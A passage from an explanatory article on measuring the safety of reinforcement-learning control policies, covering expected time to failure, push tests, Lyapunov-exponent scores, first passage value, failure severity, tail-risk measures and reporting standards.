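Another test applies stronger and stronger pushes until the system fails, but the result depends on the kind of push. In the table, the weak-feedback controller withstands the largest sudden shove, which moves $x$ instantly, but only the smallest steady push.

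Testing one kind of push at a time can also miss dangerous combinations, such as the mix of forward and backward pushes that made Talele and Byl's biped fall. Whether that biped fell depended on the timing of a push as well as its strength, so there may be no strength below which every push is safe.

This test does not require the probability of each disturbance, which a tester often doesn't know. It can also separate two policies with infinite expected times to failure, because the one that withstands larger pushes has a larger safety margin if conditions turn out worse than planned.

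### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, measure how quickly runs from neighbouring states move apart. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the starting state $s_0$ alters the state $N$ steps later. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

$$\Lambda(s_0) = \frac{1}{N}\ln\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(J^\top J)},$$

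where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The square root is the largest factor by which a small gap between two runs can grow. If a gap can quadruple in 10 steps, the exponent is $(\ln 4)/10$, or about 0.14. If every gap shrinks, it is negative.

In the linear system the exponent is $-k$ everywhere and does not depend on the distance to failure. The strong-feedback controller therefore converges fastest of the three, even though it has the shortest expected time to failure.

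Nasir and Zenati propose three scores:

- Mean boundary repulsion is the average exponent over the safe states next to an unsafe one. They interpret a high value as a strong barrier around the danger.
- Aggregated spurious attractor strength compares how densely runs end up at places other than the goal with how densely they end up at the goal.
- A time-aware version of that score counts each such place only to the extent that new runs from it fail to reach the goal.

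They tested the scores on agents at several stages of training in three small grid worlds, and on pre-trained policies for three standard control tasks. Both attractor scores were zero for a car climbing out of a valley and for a pendulum balancing upright. Both were 3.9 for a lunar lander, because the runs gathered more at other places than at the landing pad. The researchers call this policy "demonstrably unsafe", but they started the lander upright and motionless at each position, which may not represent ordinary landings.

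The boundary score is less convincing. In the grid world with scattered blocks, it was 0.0845 before training and 0.0807 after 1,200 episodes, so it did not distinguish an untrained policy from a trained one. Neighbouring runs can also move apart near an obstacle because one avoids it and the other doesn't.

Nasir and Zenati also use the exponent to guarantee that runs which start close together stay close. For the pendulum, the guarantee keeps the gap below 0.05 after 20 steps only if the two starts are within about 0.00000003 of each other, and real noise would be far larger.

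None of these tests included noise, and Nasir and Zenati leave random systems to future work. Their attractor scores can still reveal a fault that an expected time to failure may miss. If a robot gets stuck in a corner and never hits anything, its expected time to a collision is infinite, even though it never reaches its goal.

### The policy that stands still

A robot that stands still may never fall, so it can have a long expected time to failure without making any progress. One solution is to count a lack of progress as failure, as Byl and Tedrake did for their rimless wheel.

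Another solution is to add up something other than time. In *First Passage Value*, Saglam and Byl give each transition a value, such as the distance covered or the energy used, and add up the values until failure. If $r_i$ is the average value of the next step from state $i$, the recursion becomes

$$m_i = r_i + \sum_j Q_{ij}\,m_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = (I-Q)^{-1}r .$$

Setting every $r_i$ to 1 gives the expected time to failure. In the earlier three-state system, a run from the centre spends on average 1,000 steps there and 10 at the edge before it fails. If each step uses 1 unit of energy at the centre and 5 at the edge, the run uses 1,050 units on average.

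The result can change greatly depending on which value is averaged. In an example from Saglam and Byl, a traveller tends to get stuck in Paris, which is assumed to have a billion people. On average, the traveller takes 10,823 days to reach Istanbul and covers 326,000 kilometres, but spends only 128 of those days travelling.

A robot that stands still has an expected distance to failure of zero, but measuring distance can still favour extreme caution. A robot that moves one centimetre per step with a hazard of 1 in a million covers 10 kilometres on average before it fails. One that moves a metre per step with a hazard of 1 in 1,000 covers only one kilometre on average, but it moves 100 times faster. If speed matters, the tester also needs to set a minimum speed and count anything slower as failure.

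Saglam and Byl suggest combining several aims in one value, for example the number of steps minus a thousandth of the energy used. The result depends on the weights the designer chooses, as an average reward does, and can no longer be read as a number of steps or kilometres.

### Severity and recovery

Expected time to failure counts minor and severe failures equally. Suppose one robot falls every 1,000 steps on average and each fall costs $10, while another falls every 5,000 steps on average and each fall costs $100. The second robot has five times the expected time to failure, but its falls cost an average of 2 cents per step, compared with 1 cent for the first.

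If the robots go back to work after each fall, dividing the average cost of a failure by the expected time to failure gives the long-run cost of failures per unit of time. Recovery time also has to be taken into account. A robot that works for 1,000 seconds on average and then gets up by itself in 10 seconds works 99% of the time, while one that lasts 10,000 seconds on average but then waits 1,000 seconds for a technician works only 91% of the time.

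These averages make little sense for an irreparable failure, such as a death. The probability of such a failure during the planned period of use is more informative, and it should be reported separately so that frequent minor failures do not obscure it.

### The designer's choice of safe region

Which policy lasts longest can depend on where the boundary of the safe region is drawn. Suppose one policy has a feedback strength of 1 and rests at the centre, while another has a feedback strength of 2 but rests 0.4 to one side. If failure occurs at a distance $a$ from the centre, the least effort needed to cause it is $a^2$ for the centred policy and $2(a-0.4)^2$ for the other. With $a=1$, these are 1 and 0.72, so the centred policy lasts longer when the noise is weak. With $a=2$, they are 4 and 5.12, so the off-centre policy lasts longer.

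Having to choose a failure boundary is a weakness of expected time to failure, but the alternatives share it. A failure probability requires the same boundary, and a reward function involves even more choices. The best defence is to base the boundary on the task, for example by using the angle at which a robot can no longer avoid falling, and to set it before seeing any results.

If the right boundary is uncertain, a tester can report results for several boundaries. When a new boundary encloses a smaller region inside the original one, the tester can use the existing recordings to find when each run first left the smaller region, without running new experiments.

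### Early failures

A mean can conceal a large number of early failures, as with the earlier policy that usually failed at its first step but occasionally lasted a very long time. Saglam and Byl address the spread of failure times by calculating how long a run lasts with a chosen probability $p$. If the hazard is constant, this is

$$n_p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln \lambda_2} \approx (1-p)\,M,$$

where the approximation holds for $p$ close to 1. Their traveller's journey lasts at least 1,140 days with 90% probability and at least 108 days with 99% probability. It also lasts no more than 49,842 days with 99% probability, so the chance of falling between the two 99% limits is 98%.

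Multiplying these times by another quantity's average value per step gives limits for that quantity. With 99% probability, the traveller covers at least 3,200 kilometres. This method treats distance as accumulating evenly, which is reasonable for a long journey but may be quite wrong for a short one.

More seriously, the limits assume a constant hazard, so they cannot show an excess of early failures. A traveller who starts in Athens reaches Istanbul in about a day on average, far sooner than the supposed 99% limit of 108 days.

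Directly measuring the worst runs avoids this assumption. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) recommend two measures for repeated runs of a fixed policy: the conditional value at risk, which is the average result of the worst few per cent of runs, and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the results. They found that the learning algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable.

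Both measures also work for failure times. With a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 per step, the worst 5% of runs last about 25 steps on average. For the policy that fails at its first step in nine runs out of ten, the worst 5% last one step, although its mean time to failure is nearly the same. A time limit doesn't affect the average over the worst 5% if more than 5% of runs fail before reaching the limit.

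The interquartile range helps check the shape of the distribution. Under a constant hazard it is always about 1.1 times the mean, so a very different ratio shows that the mean alone does not adequately summarize the distribution.

### What a report of the metric must state

Readers can interpret an expected time to failure only if its report includes:

- the policy, whether it kept learning during the test, and how the tester chose it if there were several;
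- the safe region, including any minimum speed or progress;
- the starting states, and whether the figure includes failures before the system settled;
- the distribution, strength, limits and timing of the noise, and where it enters the system;
- the unit of time or other quantity;
- any changes in the environment during a run;
- the share of runs that failed early, and any evidence that the hazard was constant;
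- the kinds of failure, their cost and the time needed to recover.

For an estimate from runs, the supporting evidence includes the number of runs, the total running time, the number of failures, the time limit and a confidence interval. For a mesh, it includes the number of states and the result on a finer mesh. For a proof, it includes the model and whether the figure is a lower or an upper bound.

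Chan and colleagues add that every algorithm in a comparison must have the same environment settings, random seeds and number of test runs. They also separate variation between runs of one policy from variation between training runs. A thousand runs of one policy give a good estimate of its expected time to failure, but they show little about the method that trained it. This is why You and colleagues trained each method 20 times.

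Rankings can reverse as the noise changes, so a comparison should also cover more than one noise strength, ideally including the strength expected in use.

A report on an imaginary walking robot might state that the tester chose the policy with the highest training reward out of five and ran it on level ground, where each step's height varied independently with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The robot began each of 200 runs standing and walked for up to 1,000 steps. It took 195,000 steps in total and fell 10 times, once within the first 100 steps of a run. This gives an expected time to failure of 19,500 steps, with a 95% interval from about 10,500 to 41,000. Because the runs stopped at 1,000 steps, the report should also state that the estimate assumes the chance of falling at each step stays the same after that.
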